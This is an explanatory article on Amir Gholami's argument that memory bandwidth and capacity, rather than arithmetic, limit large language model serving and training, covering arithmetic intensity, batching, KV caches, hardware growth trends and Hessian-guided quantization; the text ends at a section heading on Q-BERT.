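# Amir Gholami on the memory wall as a limit on AI scaling

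## Gholami's background and why generating text is limited by memory

Amir Gholami is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on making neural networks more efficient to train and run. In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Gholami, Yao and colleagues argue that the main limit on large AI models is shifting from arithmetic to moving data. Chips have improved faster at multiplying numbers than at fetching them, and the extra multiplying power is wasted if the numbers arrive late.

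The argument involves three properties of hardware. Memory capacity is how many bytes a chip's memory can hold. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second can move between that memory and the chip's arithmetic units. Interconnect bandwidth is how many bytes per second can move between chips, which matters once a model is too big for one chip. Chips built for AI arithmetic, such as GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs, are called accelerators. Large accelerators keep their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the accelerator.

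### Career

Gholami came to AI from scientific computing. According to *Amir Gholami*, a biography from the 2017 supercomputing conference (SC17), he earned his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin with George Biros, working on automatic analysis of medical images containing tumors, and wrote parallel programs that ran on as many as 200,000 processor cores. By 2017 he was a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley under Kurt Keutzer, and SC19 still listed him as a postdoc in 2019.

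According to UXL Foundation's *Amir Gholami AI HPC 2022* (2022), he also belonged to the Nvidia team that first made it possible to train neural networks with 16-bit numbers, a change it credits with increasing computing power more than tenfold. So his work helped widen the gap between computing power and memory that he later wrote about.

Gholami's early Berkeley papers were about splitting training across processors and training on large batches of examples. They included a finding that K-FAC, a training method that uses second-derivative information, scales inefficiently to large batches. The 2024 paper lists his affiliations as Berkeley and the International Computer Science Institute. An online list of publications titled *Amir Gholami*, which runs to August 2025, also places him at Berkeley.

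### The memory wall before AI

Complaints about slow memory are older than language models. In *Why Aren't Operating Systems Getting Faster As Fast as Hardware?*, Ousterhout (1990) ran eight benchmarks on ten computers. One benchmark copied large blocks of data from one part of memory to another. A MicroVAX II, which Ousterhout rated at 0.9 million instructions per second (MIPS), copied 3.7 megabytes per second per MIPS. A DECstation 5000, with a processor twenty times as fast, copied only 0.7 megabytes per second per MIPS. Part of the drop was a one-time effect of a new style of processor design, but Ousterhout expected memory to keep improving more slowly than processors and warned that "some classes of applications may be limited by memory performance."

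The name came five years later. Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, started from the formula for the average time a processor needs to get a piece of data:

t_avg = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m

Here p is the chance that the data is already in the cache, a small fast memory close to the processor. The time to read the cache is t_c, and the time to read main memory, or DRAM, is t_m. Wulf and McKee set t_c to one processor cycle and assumed a perfect cache, one that misses only when a program uses a piece of data for the first time. In most programs, 20 to 40 percent of instructions refer to memory. At 20 percent, every fifth instruction needs memory, so once the average access takes more than five cycles, memory alone determines the running time and a faster processor doesn't shorten it.

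If 99 percent of accesses hit the cache, a system reaches the wall when a DRAM access takes about 400 cycles, which brings the average access to 5 cycles (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 401 = 5). Wulf and McKee assumed that processors would improve by 80 percent a year and DRAM by 7 percent, and projected an average access of 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010.

Gholami and colleagues retell Wulf and McKee's 1995 example as a program that finds 80 percent of its data in cache and fetches the other 20 percent from DRAM. In the original, 20 percent was the share of instructions that access memory, and the cache hit rates considered ranged from 90 to 99.8 percent. The slip matters little, because both versions show that a small share of slow accesses can limit the speed of the whole program.

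A more serious problem is that Wulf and McKee's 1995 argument holds the miss rate fixed as processors speed up. In *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, Anton Ertl of TU Wien objects that first-time misses depend on how much memory a program touches, and hardly at all on how many instructions it executes. Slow memory will barely affect a program that works for hours on a small amount of data. Programmers can also rearrange their code to reuse what the cache already holds. Ertl accepts that the gap between processors and memory is widening and that some programs are memory-bound, meaning limited by memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic speed, but he rejects the idea that every program ends up that way. Wulf and McKee themselves wrote that their prediction was "probably wrong too."

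Ertl's objection seems right, so anyone worried that memory will limit AI has to show both that the gap is widening and that language models use a lot of data but do little computation on each byte.

### Arithmetic intensity and the ridge point

The standard measure of how much use a program gets out of its data is arithmetic intensity: the arithmetic operations a task performs per byte it moves from or to memory. (A capital letter matters in what follows. FLOPs are a number of arithmetic operations, while FLOPS is the number a chip can do per second.) Each chip has a matching figure, its ridge point, which is its peak FLOPS divided by its memory bandwidth. A task whose arithmetic intensity falls below the ridge point is memory-bound. The ridge point goes by "machine balance" in ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), a set of training slides from Argonne National Laboratory, along with the rule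 that connects the two numbers:

attainable FLOPS = the smaller of (peak FLOPS) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Nvidia's H100 accelerator can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and move about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its HBM. These figures come from *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online book that Jacob Austin and colleagues wrote at Google DeepMind in 2025. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a ridge point of about 295 operations per byte. The chapter's figures give Google's TPU v5e a ridge point of 240 and the newer TPU v6e one of nearly 570, because arithmetic speed rose more than fourfold while bandwidth only doubled.

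What is the arithmetic intensity of a language model? Most of its work is matrix multiplication, so it is enough to look at one multiplication. Take a matrix of weights with D rows and F columns, stored in 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, and multiply it by a batch of B vectors. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per vector, which makes 2BDF operations. The chip has to read 2DF bytes of weights and 2BD bytes of input, and write 2BF bytes of output. Therefore:

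arithmetic intensity = 2BDF / (2BD + 2DF + 2BF) ≈ B

The approximation holds when B is small compared with D and F, which usually exceed 8,000 in large models. The arithmetic intensity is therefore roughly the number of vectors that share one reading of the weights. With a single vector, the chip does about one operation per byte, although an H100 can do 295. Under the exact formula, the break-even batch is about 318 vectors when D and F are both 8,000. In practice it is a little lower, because H100s usually reach only 80 to 85 percent of their advertised peak.

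A whole model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and an ordinary model uses every weight for every token. To write one token for one user, an H100 therefore has to read all 16 GB, which takes about 4.8 milliseconds and limits it to about 210 tokens per second. The 16 billion arithmetic operations for that token take only about 16 microseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

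A cache does not help here. According to Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, an H100 has about 50 MB of cache, enough to hold 0.3 percent of the model. The chip has to read the other 99.7 percent before it needs the first weights again, and by then newer data has replaced them. Ertl conceded that this sort of program could hit the memory wall.

The ceiling of 210 tokens per second applies only to one H100 that reads 16-bit weights once per token. Two H100s that each hold half the weights can read them in half the time, which doubles the ceiling to about 420 before accounting for the delay of passing results between chips. Erdil, who works at the research group Epoch, shows that this delay grows with the number of chips, so past some point adding another GPU makes each token take longer. In 2024, commercial providers were serving Llama 3 8B, a model of this size, at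 about 400 tokens per second. Either splitting the model across chips or storing its weights in fewer bits would account for that speed.

### Prompts, answers and batches

Arithmetic intensity is roughly the number of vectors processed each time the weights are read, so processing more vectors per read keeps the chip busier. The extra vectors can come from two sources.

One is the user's own prompt. A model handles a request in two phases, which imec's *What is your GPU* describes in terms of what each does with stored data. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once. Decoding then produces the answer one token at a time. In prefill, the model already has every token of the prompt, so a single reading of the weights serves all of them. Give the 8-billion-parameter model a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and the H100 still needs 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights, but the arithmetic now takes about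 16 milliseconds. The chip is busy, and arithmetic sets the pace. Decoding has no such luck, because the model cannot start on the second word of its answer until it has chosen the first. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes at least 4.8 *seconds*, nearly 300 times as long as the prompt, for about the same amount of arithmetic. (Both figures leave out attention, which comes up below.)

The other place to look is other users. A server can collect requests and decode them together, one token each per step, and the number of requests it processes together is the batch size. Erdil writes the time per step as the larger of two quantities:

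(bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × number of weights × batch size ÷ FLOPS)

The time needed to read the weights from memory does not depend on the batch size, but the time needed for arithmetic grows with it. Until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, adding users barely slows generation. For 16-bit weights on an H100, the two times are equal at a batch size of about 295, where the chip could in theory produce some 62,000 tokens per second in total, but no more than 210 for each user. Batching makes tokens cheaper but doesn't make anyone's answer arrive sooner, so a provider that wants quick answers has reason to keep its batches small. NVIDIA likewise tells developers that decoding for users who need fast responses runs with few simultaneous requests and is memory-bound.

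Besides its weights, a language model has to read stored data about earlier tokens when it generates text. Nearly all language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to relate each token to the ones before it. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* that the model turns each token into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it, and uses the resulting scores to take a weighted mix of their values. Earlier keys and values do not change as the answer grows, so the model stores them instead of computing them again at every step. This store is called the KV cache, and the model reads it again for each new token.

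Users can share weights, but each generally needs a separate KV cache because their conversations differ. An exercise in How To Scale Your Model considers a computation much like standard attention during decoding, in which each vector in a batch needs its own matrix and all numbers are stored in 8 bits. The arithmetic intensity is about 2 whatever the batch size, so the computation stays memory-bound on practically any accelerator.

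Batching therefore works well when conversations are short and the weights make up most of the memory traffic. As conversations get longer, a growing share of the traffic comes from the KV cache, which batching cannot reduce. Gholami and his co-authors wrote in *XQuant* (2025) that the KV cache becomes the main memory bottleneck with long contexts and large batches.

### The BERT and GPT-2 measurements

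Gholami and colleagues supported the argument by comparing three small models. BERT-Base and BERT-Large are encoders, which take in a whole text at once, much as prefill does. GPT-2 is a decoder, which writes one token at a time. The models were well chosen, because the smallest GPT-2 and BERT-Base both have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. The two do roughly the same arithmetic for a text of a given length, but in a different order.

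Kim and colleagues, whose survey Gholami co-wrote, give the fuller account. They calculated the operations and the bytes moved, assuming 8-bit numbers and a local memory large enough to hold both matrices in any multiplication. The only thing they measured was running time, on an Intel Gold 6242, a server CPU. The batch size was 1, and GPT-2 received no prompt, so it had to generate the entire text. For BERT-Base, Kim and colleagues calculated:

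| Tokens in the text | Operations (billions) | Bytes moved (billions) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 22.4 | 0.14 | 160 |
| 512 | 97.0 | 0.42 | 231 |
| 4,096 | 1,323.7 | 11.22 | 118 |

Memory can limit encoders too. As the input gets longer, their arithmetic intensity first rises, because more tokens share each reading of the weights. It then falls, because attention compares every token with every other and the tables of scores grow with the square of the length. At 4,096 tokens, the nonlinear operations, including the softmax step that normalizes those scores, account for 1 percent of the arithmetic and 49 percent of the memory traffic.

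GPT-2 does far worse, at roughly 2 operations for each weight it loads. Twelve layers of this size hold about 85 million weights, or 85 MB at 8 bits. To write 512 tokens, GPT-2 has to read those weights 512 times, moving about 43 billion bytes. BERT-Base moves 0.42 billion bytes for a text of the same length, about a hundredth as much, while doing similar arithmetic. On the Intel chip, GPT-2 was the slowest of the three models at every length tested, even though BERT-Large does more arithmetic.

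The calculated part of this result carries over well to a modern service, since it follows from the shapes of the matrices and would be the same on any chip. The measured part is weaker evidence. Running time alone cannot separate the time spent on memory traffic from the other overhead of making 512 small passes through a model instead of one large one, and Kim and colleagues say only that the slowdown is "mostly" due to low arithmetic intensity. A cleaner test would have changed only the memory bandwidth. But the CPU measurement probably understates the problem, because CPUs have far less arithmetic capacity to leave idle than GPUs, and Gholami and colleagues note that CPUs do much better than GPUs on tasks limited by bandwidth.

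A larger doubt is about batch size. Gholami and colleagues state their result for decoders "at low batch sizes" and add in a footnote that it may not hold for every use. Summarizing a long document is mostly prefill, and with a large batch, decoding again multiplies one matrix by another. Yet in their abstract they call memory the primary bottleneck in AI applications, "particularly in serving." Testing one request at a time cannot establish that, because a busy service can put hundreds of requests in a batch. Whether memory is the bottleneck there depends on how long the conversations are and how quickly users want their replies, and the BERT and GPT-2 comparison did not vary the number of users or the length of their prompts.

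## The growth-rate argument and how it has held up

Low arithmetic intensity would be a passing problem if memory were improving faster than arithmetic. Gholami and colleagues argue that memory is falling further behind, while models outgrow the chips that run them:

1. Over 20 years, the peak FLOPS of server hardware grew 3.0× every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6× and interconnect bandwidth 1.4×. In total that is about 60,000×, 100× and 30×.
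2. From 2018 to 2022, large Transformers grew 410× in parameters (their weights) and 750× in training compute every two years. The memory on a single chip grew 2×.
3. So moving data will soon be the main limit on serving large models, and training larger ones will become very costly.

Each rate is the slope of a regression line fitted to the points on a chart. The chart of models leaves out recommendation systems. Gholami's 2021 blog post of the same title put parameter growth at 240× every two years, and people still cite that lower figure.

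### Is memory falling behind?

Memory is falling behind, but how fast depends on which arithmetic one counts. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covered 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023 and found computing speed doubling every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1. Converted to the same units, the two sets of figures look very different:

| | Gholami and colleagues | Epoch AI |
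|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOPS, growth per two years | 3.0× | 1.8× |
| Memory bandwidth, growth per two years | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| Gap between them, growth per two years | 1.9× | 1.3× |
| Gap after 20 years at these rates | 600× | 14× |

Most of the difference comes from number formats. Epoch's trend covers only 32-bit arithmetic, but AI chips have moved to shorter numbers and special circuits for multiplying matrices. On average, a chip that supports these runs 16-bit arithmetic about 8 times as fast as 32-bit, and 8-bit arithmetic about 13 times as fast. The gap in Epoch's data widened 5.6-fold at 32 bits between 2010 and 2023. With the eightfold gain from 16-bit arithmetic included, it widened 45-fold, or 1.8× every two years, which is close to Gholami's rate.

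So the two sources roughly agree about the past, and more than half of the widening came from the change of number format. Gholami and colleagues credit 16-bit arithmetic with a gain of more than 10×. Without a 10× gain, their 60,000× increase would be 6,000×, or 2.4× every two years.

This matters for the forecast because shorter numbers also take up less memory. A chip that switches from 32 bits to 16 can fetch twice as many numbers per second through the same memory, which offsets part of the gap the switch opens between arithmetic speed and memory speed. The shortening also can't continue for long, because the newest chips already do 4-bit arithmetic and few halvings are left.

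The rack specifications in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) show where things have gone since the H100. Dividing by the 72 chips in each rack gives, per chip:

| | H100 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity (GB) | 80 | 186 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) | 3.35 | 8 | 8 |
| Fastest arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 1,980 (8-bit) | 10,000 (4-bit) | 15,000 (4-bit) |
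| Ridge point at that format | 591 | 1,250 | 1,875 |

Nvidia raised 4-bit arithmetic speed by half from the GB200 to the GB300 and left memory bandwidth unchanged, as Gholami's trend would suggest. But a service that kept using 8-bit numbers from the H100 to the GB300 would have seen almost no change in the ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth. The GB300 does 8-bit arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as the H100, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), and has 2.4 times the bandwidth.

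The 1.4× growth rate for interconnect looks too low for the chips in today's large clusters. PCI Express, the standard link between accelerators and the rest of a computer, went from 32 GB per second in 2011 to 128 in 2023, by Epoch AI's figures. That is only 1.3× every two years. But the H100 also has NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between chips, which carries 900 GB per second. If we compare the fastest link at each date, bandwidth grew about 1.7× every two years.

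### Did models outgrow their chips?

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. Growth of 410× would have produced a model with 72 trillion by 2022, and even the blog post's 240× would have produced one with 42 trillion. Google's PaLM, among the largest models of 2022, had 540 billion.

Growth in model size has stayed slow since then, at least among models whose parameter counts are public. Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI ranked in May 2026 as the most capable open model, has 1 trillion parameters, about six times as many as GPT-3. Closed models may well be larger, and Epoch guesses from prices that GPT-5.5 is, but a model would need to be many times larger than Kimi K2.6 to approach the old trend. Gholami and colleagues had already written that growth of 410× "is not going to be feasible for long."

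Chips have roughly kept pace with this slower growth. At 16 bits per weight, GPT-3 takes up 350 GB and would need five 80 GB accelerators, while Kimi K2.6 would need seven GB300s. Epoch assumes 4-bit weights for Kimi K2.6, so the model takes up 500 GB and fits on two GB300s, before counting any KV cache.

Training compute has also grown far more slowly than 750× every two years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020, or 25× every two years. Compute has still grown much faster than parameter counts, because developers have used the extra compute for things other than larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that the large models of the time had too little training data for their size, and developers began to train smaller models on more text. Since late 2024, developers have also used compute for reasoning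 models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Models produce this text by decoding, the part of running a model that memory limits most.

Kimi K2.6 also shows how a model can have many parameters and do little arithmetic. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its weights sit in separate blocks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. Any one token uses 32 billion of the trillion parameters. Once a batch has more than about 100 users, however, nearly every expert has some token to process, so the hardware has to read all 500 GB anyway. For a batch of B tokens:

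arithmetic intensity = (2 × 32 billion × B) ÷ 500 billion bytes ≈ 0.13 × B

A model of the same size that used every weight for every token would reach 4 × B, so the design cuts the arithmetic on each byte of weights by a factor of about 31. Gholami and colleagues were wrong about how many parameters models would have, but the models developers built instead need more memory access per operation.

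### Is memory the main limit on serving?

The BERT and GPT-2 comparison used one request at a time. Epoch AI modeled a busier service, in which a GB200 rack runs Kimi K2.6 for B users at once, and each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. The model gives these times in milliseconds:

| | Arithmetic | Memory traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1.0 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decoding all 1,000 tokens | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

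A server can overlap prefill and decoding by processing the next users' prompts on arithmetic units that decoding leaves idle. The larger column total then sets the limit. The totals are 1.5 × B for arithmetic and about 869 + 0.5 × B for memory, and they are equal at about 870 users. The rack is limited by memory with fewer users and by arithmetic with more.

Longer prompts lower the crossover, to 130 users at 25,000 tokens, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. This applies when the model reads a prompt for the first time. If the server has kept the KV cache from an earlier turn, it can skip most of that arithmetic.

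The 870 figure also assumes that chips reach their advertised speeds. When Epoch fitted its model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design, the best fit had chips reaching 65 percent of their peak arithmetic and only 30 percent of their peak bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also reflects time spent on communication between chips. Using those percentages in the formula raises the crossover from 870 users to about 4,500. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check together, lowers it again. A well-run service could therefore be above or below the crossover, so "memory is the bottleneck in serving" is too strong as a general claim, though it holds up well for decoding alone.

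Users' patience also limits batch size. In November 2026, the benchmarking group MLCommons tested Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system. According to Nexithon Technologies, increasing simultaneous requests from 5 to 1,536 raised total output from 804 to 48,929 tokens per second but cut each user's speed from 161 to 32 tokens per second. At the higher load, one in ten requests took more than nine seconds to return a first token.

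#### Bandwidth per chip and bandwidth worldwide

Worldwide, the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown faster than their total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, and that this total has grown 4.1× a year (4.0× to 4.5× in its notes on method). Total computing power has grown 3.4× a year.

Selling more chips raises both totals by the same factor, so sales alone can't explain the difference. The average chip must have gained bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed. One likely cause is Nvidia's H200, which took over from the H100 in late 2024. It does arithmetic at the same speed but has 76 percent more memory and about 40 percent more bandwidth.

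The worldwide total determines how many people AI companies can serve. It has much less effect on the speed of a single answer, which depends on the few chips that produce it and the links between them. Epoch AI expects arithmetic rather than memory to be the worldwide limit in the long run because arithmetic is growing more slowly, the reverse of what Gholami and colleagues predicted.

Total bandwidth leaves out memory capacity and the links between chips, both of which matter for serving. Epoch's Inference Performance Index includes both. Li (2026) introduced the index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* as a way to compare chips beyond their FLOPS. It estimates how much of a fixed workload each chip can serve. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index rates a GB300 at about 25 times an H100 for agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task using tools.

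Memory capacity probably explains much of how a chip with 2.5 times the arithmetic and 2.4 times the bandwidth can do 25 times the work. Kimi K2.6, for example, has 500 GB of weights. Eight H100s hold 640 GB, which leaves 140 GB for KV caches, or 17.5 GB per chip. A GB300 rack holds 20,700 GB and needs only one copy of the weights for all 72 chips, which leaves about 280 GB per chip. That is 16 times as much room, so each batch can include many more long conversations. The links between chips also help. A GB300 in a group of 72 rates about 1.9 times as high as a B300 in a group of eight, although both use the same generation of silicon.

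In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to chip sales and found that capacity for agentic work grew 4.6×, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. These are modeled capacities, and a different workload would give different numbers. The results support Gholami's point that FLOPS are a poor guide to what a chip can do, but they count against the forecast. If memory and interconnect had held chips back more each year, useful capacity would have grown more slowly than FLOPS, but it grew nearly twice as fast.

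#### The price of memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52 percent of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025, according to PulseAugur's *epoch.ai*, which summarizes an Epoch AI study. Epoch AI also found that AI chips used over 90 percent of the HBM produced in 2025, and that prices jumped in early 2026 as demand exceeded supply.

With more than 90 percent of the HBM supply already going to AI, AI chipmakers can gain at most about 11 percent more by outbidding other buyers. Any further increase has to come from new production. Gholami and colleagues wrote about the speed and size of memory on a chip and did not discuss an HBM shortage. But a shortage can limit serving models just as much, and it is perhaps the best recent evidence that memory is scarce.

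### Is data movement limiting training?

In training, as in prefill, thousands of tokens share each read of the weights, so the bottleneck is more likely to be the links between chips. To finish a larger training run in the same time, a developer has to spread it over more chips. Each chip then does less arithmetic per step but still has to exchange results with the others, and eventually the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic. Bigger batches would give each chip more to do, but past a certain size the extra examples improve the model very little.

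In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024), Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated the scale at which data movement starts to limit training. In their baseline model, chips in a three-month run lose much of their efficiency above about 10^28 FLOPs. Above about 10^31 FLOPs, a run of that length becomes impossible even at low efficiency. Both limits would be higher if developers could train with much larger batches or built models with fewer and wider layers.

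As of July 2026, the largest training run with a public estimate was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs according to Epoch AI, a twentieth of the first limit of 10^28. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and companies rarely publish such figures. If the largest runs have kept growing 5× a year since then, they are now near 2.5 × 10^27 and would pass 10^28 in about ten months. This extrapolates from one model, but it suggests that data movement could soon constrain training.

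The memory wall doesn't seem to have limited AI scaling so far. Gholami and colleagues expected the cost of training to rise exponentially, and it has, by 3.5× a year according to Epoch AI. But compute rose 5× a year over a similar period, so each operation became about 30 percent cheaper every year. Training costs more because developers buy much more compute. If data movement had caused the increase, the price of a useful operation would probably have risen, or at least stopped falling.

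### The advice to chip designers

Gholami and colleagues say that it is hard to raise a chip's arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth at the same time, and that designers have mostly favored arithmetic speed. They suggest giving up some peak FLOPS to build a chip somewhere between a CPU and a GPU, with better caches and more DRAM, possibly in several layers of different speeds.

Designers have followed the advice to add memory capacity. An H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and a GB300 has 3.6 times the memory of an H100. They have mostly ignored the advice to give up some arithmetic performance. Google's TPU v6e gained far more arithmetic performance than bandwidth, and the step from the GB200 to the GB300 also favored arithmetic.

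Cerebras comes closer to the advice on caching, though it was building such chips before the 2024 paper. Its WSE-3 is a single chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, and according to youngju.dev (2026) it has 44 GB of on-chip memory, a bandwidth of 21,000 trillion bytes per second and a speed of 125,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its ridge point is therefore about 6, against 295 for an H100, so even a small batch can keep it busy. But 44 GB is little room for a large model, and Kimi K2.6 would need 12 of these wafers for its weights alone.

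Other designers now build different chips for different work instead of looking for one compromise. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that more chips will specialize because agents vary so much in the balance of arithmetic and memory they need, and it cites Nvidia's Rubin CPX as an early case. Nvidia designed the chip for prefill and gave it cheaper memory than HBM, which makes sense because arithmetic limits prefill.

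Layered memory has also caught on outside the chip. SemiAnalysis, which tests AI hardware, now benchmarks agentic coding with KV caches that servers move out of HBM. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tried this on a server with eight B300s and 512 active coding sessions. Nexithon Technologies reports that with HBM alone, 60 percent of the prefill work was repeated processing of earlier text. Adding a shared layer of flash storage raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold. WEKA has an obvious interest in that result, but the repeated work shows how too little memory capacity can waste computation.

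Gholami had a possible conflict of interest. The 2024 paper discloses that he was funded by Samsung's research institute, SAIT. Samsung makes HBM and stands to gain if designers put more memory on their chips. Samsung and Intel also sponsored Keutzer's lab, and the paper praises Intel's CPUs for bandwidth-limited work. The paper states that its conclusions are not necessarily those of the sponsors. The funding is a reason to check the growth rates against other sources, and Epoch's 2023 data support the hardware trend after allowing for differences in number formats. The forecast that memory would increasingly limit model serving has less support, since Epoch's later figures suggest the opposite.

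## Storing model weights in fewer bits

Chip designers have mostly left the gap between arithmetic and memory speeds in place, so software developers have to work around it. The direct way is quantization, which means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. When memory is the bottleneck, a chip runs faster if it has fewer bytes to read, and much of Gholami's research is on reducing the number of bytes without making the model worse.

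The 8-billion-weight model from the earlier example takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and 4 GB at 4 bits. An H100 can read the 4-bit version in 1.2 milliseconds per token instead of 4.8, which raises the maximum speed for one user from about 210 tokens per second to about 840. The arithmetic is no faster, because the chip expands each weight back to 16 bits just before multiplying.

The gain shrinks as the batch grows. With 4-bit weights, reading and arithmetic take equal time at about 74 users instead of 295. Up to 74 users, each step is four times as fast. With 150 users it is about twice as fast, and above 295 arithmetic was already the limit, so smaller weights save space but no time. (These figures leave out the KV cache.)

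### Rounding weights to a grid

Uniform quantization, the simplest method, rounds each weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. Gholami, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference*, write it as:

Q(r) = Int(r / S) − Z

Here r is the original weight and Int rounds to a whole number. The scale S is the spacing of the grid, and the zero point Z is a whole number that shifts the results so that the stored codes start at 0. If the weights run from α to β and each code has b bits, then:

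S = (β − α) / (2^b − 1)

To get an approximate weight back, the chip computes S × (Q + Z). Take four weights that run from −0.60 to 0.90. Four bits allow 16 codes, so S is 1.50 / 15 = 0.10, and Z is −6:

| Weight | Weight ÷ S | Rounded | Stored code | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | −6.0 | −6 | 0 | −0.60 |
| −0.13 | −1.3 | −1 | 5 | −0.10 |
| 0.24 | 2.4 | 2 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 9 | 15 | 0.90 |

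No weight moves by more than half of S, but one outlier can make S so large that the differences between all the other weights disappear. If the last weight were 9.00 instead of 0.90, S would rise to 0.64, and both −0.13 and 0.24 would come back as 0.

A separate scale for each part of the model reduces the rounding error. A scale can cover a whole layer, one channel (the weights that produce one output) or a small group of weights. A scale that covers fewer weights fits them better, but the chip has to store and apply more scales.

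Developers can quantize a model after training, which is fast and needs little or no data but loses more accuracy at low precision. They can also retrain the model with rounded weights, which can take several hundred passes through the data. A rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is almost always zero and can't be used to adjust the weights. Developers usually fix this by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient, which works well in practice except at extremes such as 1 bit.

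The last choice is whether to do the arithmetic in low precision too. In 2021 Gholami and colleagues generally preferred to, because low-precision circuits are faster and use less energy. They made an exception for tasks limited by bandwidth, such as recommendation systems, where storing the weights in few bits is enough and the arithmetic can stay in high precision. Decoding for a few users is also limited by bandwidth, so this exception became very important for language models.

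### Finding the weights that tolerate error

Rounding some weights harms a model far more than rounding others. To identify the sensitive weights, Gholami's group repeatedly used the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the model's loss (the measure of error that training reduces). In *HAWQ*, Dong, Yao and colleagues (2019) explain why the gradient is inadequate for this. The curve y = ½ax² has a slope of zero at its lowest point whatever the value of a, but a small step away from that point raises y much more when a is large.

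The same holds for a model with many weights. If rounding changes the weights w by Δ, the loss becomes approximately:

L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient and H is the Hessian. Training stops, ideally, at a minimum, where g is zero. That leaves only the last term. If we also ignore interactions between weights, it becomes a sum over individual weights:

rise in loss ≈ ½ × Σ hᵢΔᵢ²

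where hᵢ is the curvature for weight i. A rounding error of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 if the curvature is 100 and by 0.005 if it is 1. Each extra bit roughly halves the grid spacing and so cuts the squared error to a quarter. A weight with 16 times the curvature of another therefore needs about two more bits to do the same harm. The reasoning is older than Gholami's work: Optimal Brain Damage, a method from around 1990, used it to decide which weights to delete.

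#### Measuring curvature without the matrix

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights would have 6.4 × 10^19 entries, far too many to store. In *PyHessian* (2019), Yao, Gholami and colleagues released software that avoids building it. The program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with a random vector v, and differentiates the result. This gives Hv, the Hessian multiplied by v, and takes about as much computation as one ordinary backward pass through the network.

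Suppose every entry of v is +1 or −1 at random. In the product vᵀHv, each diagonal entry of H is multiplied by 1, while each off-diagonal entry gets a random sign. Averaging over many random vectors cancels the off-diagonal entries and leaves the sum of the diagonal, called the trace. Dividing the trace by the number of weights gives a layer's average curvature.

#### Choosing bits layer by layer

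HAWQ used curvature to give sensitive layers more bits. A network with 50 layers and four choices of precision for each has about 10^30 possible settings, too many to try, so Dong and colleagues ranked blocks of layers by their largest curvature in any direction, divided by the number of weights, and then retrained the quantized model. On Inception-V3, a network that classifies photographs, this shrank the weights from 91.2 MB to 7.57 MB and lowered accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark from 77.45 to 75.52 percent.

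The best evidence that curvature matters comes from a test that reversed the ranking, giving the most bits to the least sensitive blocks. The reversed model was larger but reached only 66.72 percent, against 74.36 percent for the normal order with the same simplified retraining.

HAWQ gave only a ranking, so a person still had to pick the number of bits. In *HAWQ-V2*, Dong, Yao and colleagues (2019) automated that step and replaced the largest curvature with the average. In their example, 100x² + y² and 100x² + 99y² have the same largest curvature, but the second is much more sensitive to changes in y. Their proof that the average is the better measure assumes that rounding error spreads evenly over all directions. The change helped only a little in practice, raising Inception-V3's accuracy from 75.52 to 75.68 percent at the same size of 7.57 MB.

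In *HAWQV3* (2020), ResNet50, another image classifier, reached 74.24 percent accuracy with 4-bit weights throughout and 75.39 percent with a mixture of 4 and 8 bits. The mixed version needed 43 percent more memory.

#### Q-BERT and models that are not at a minimum

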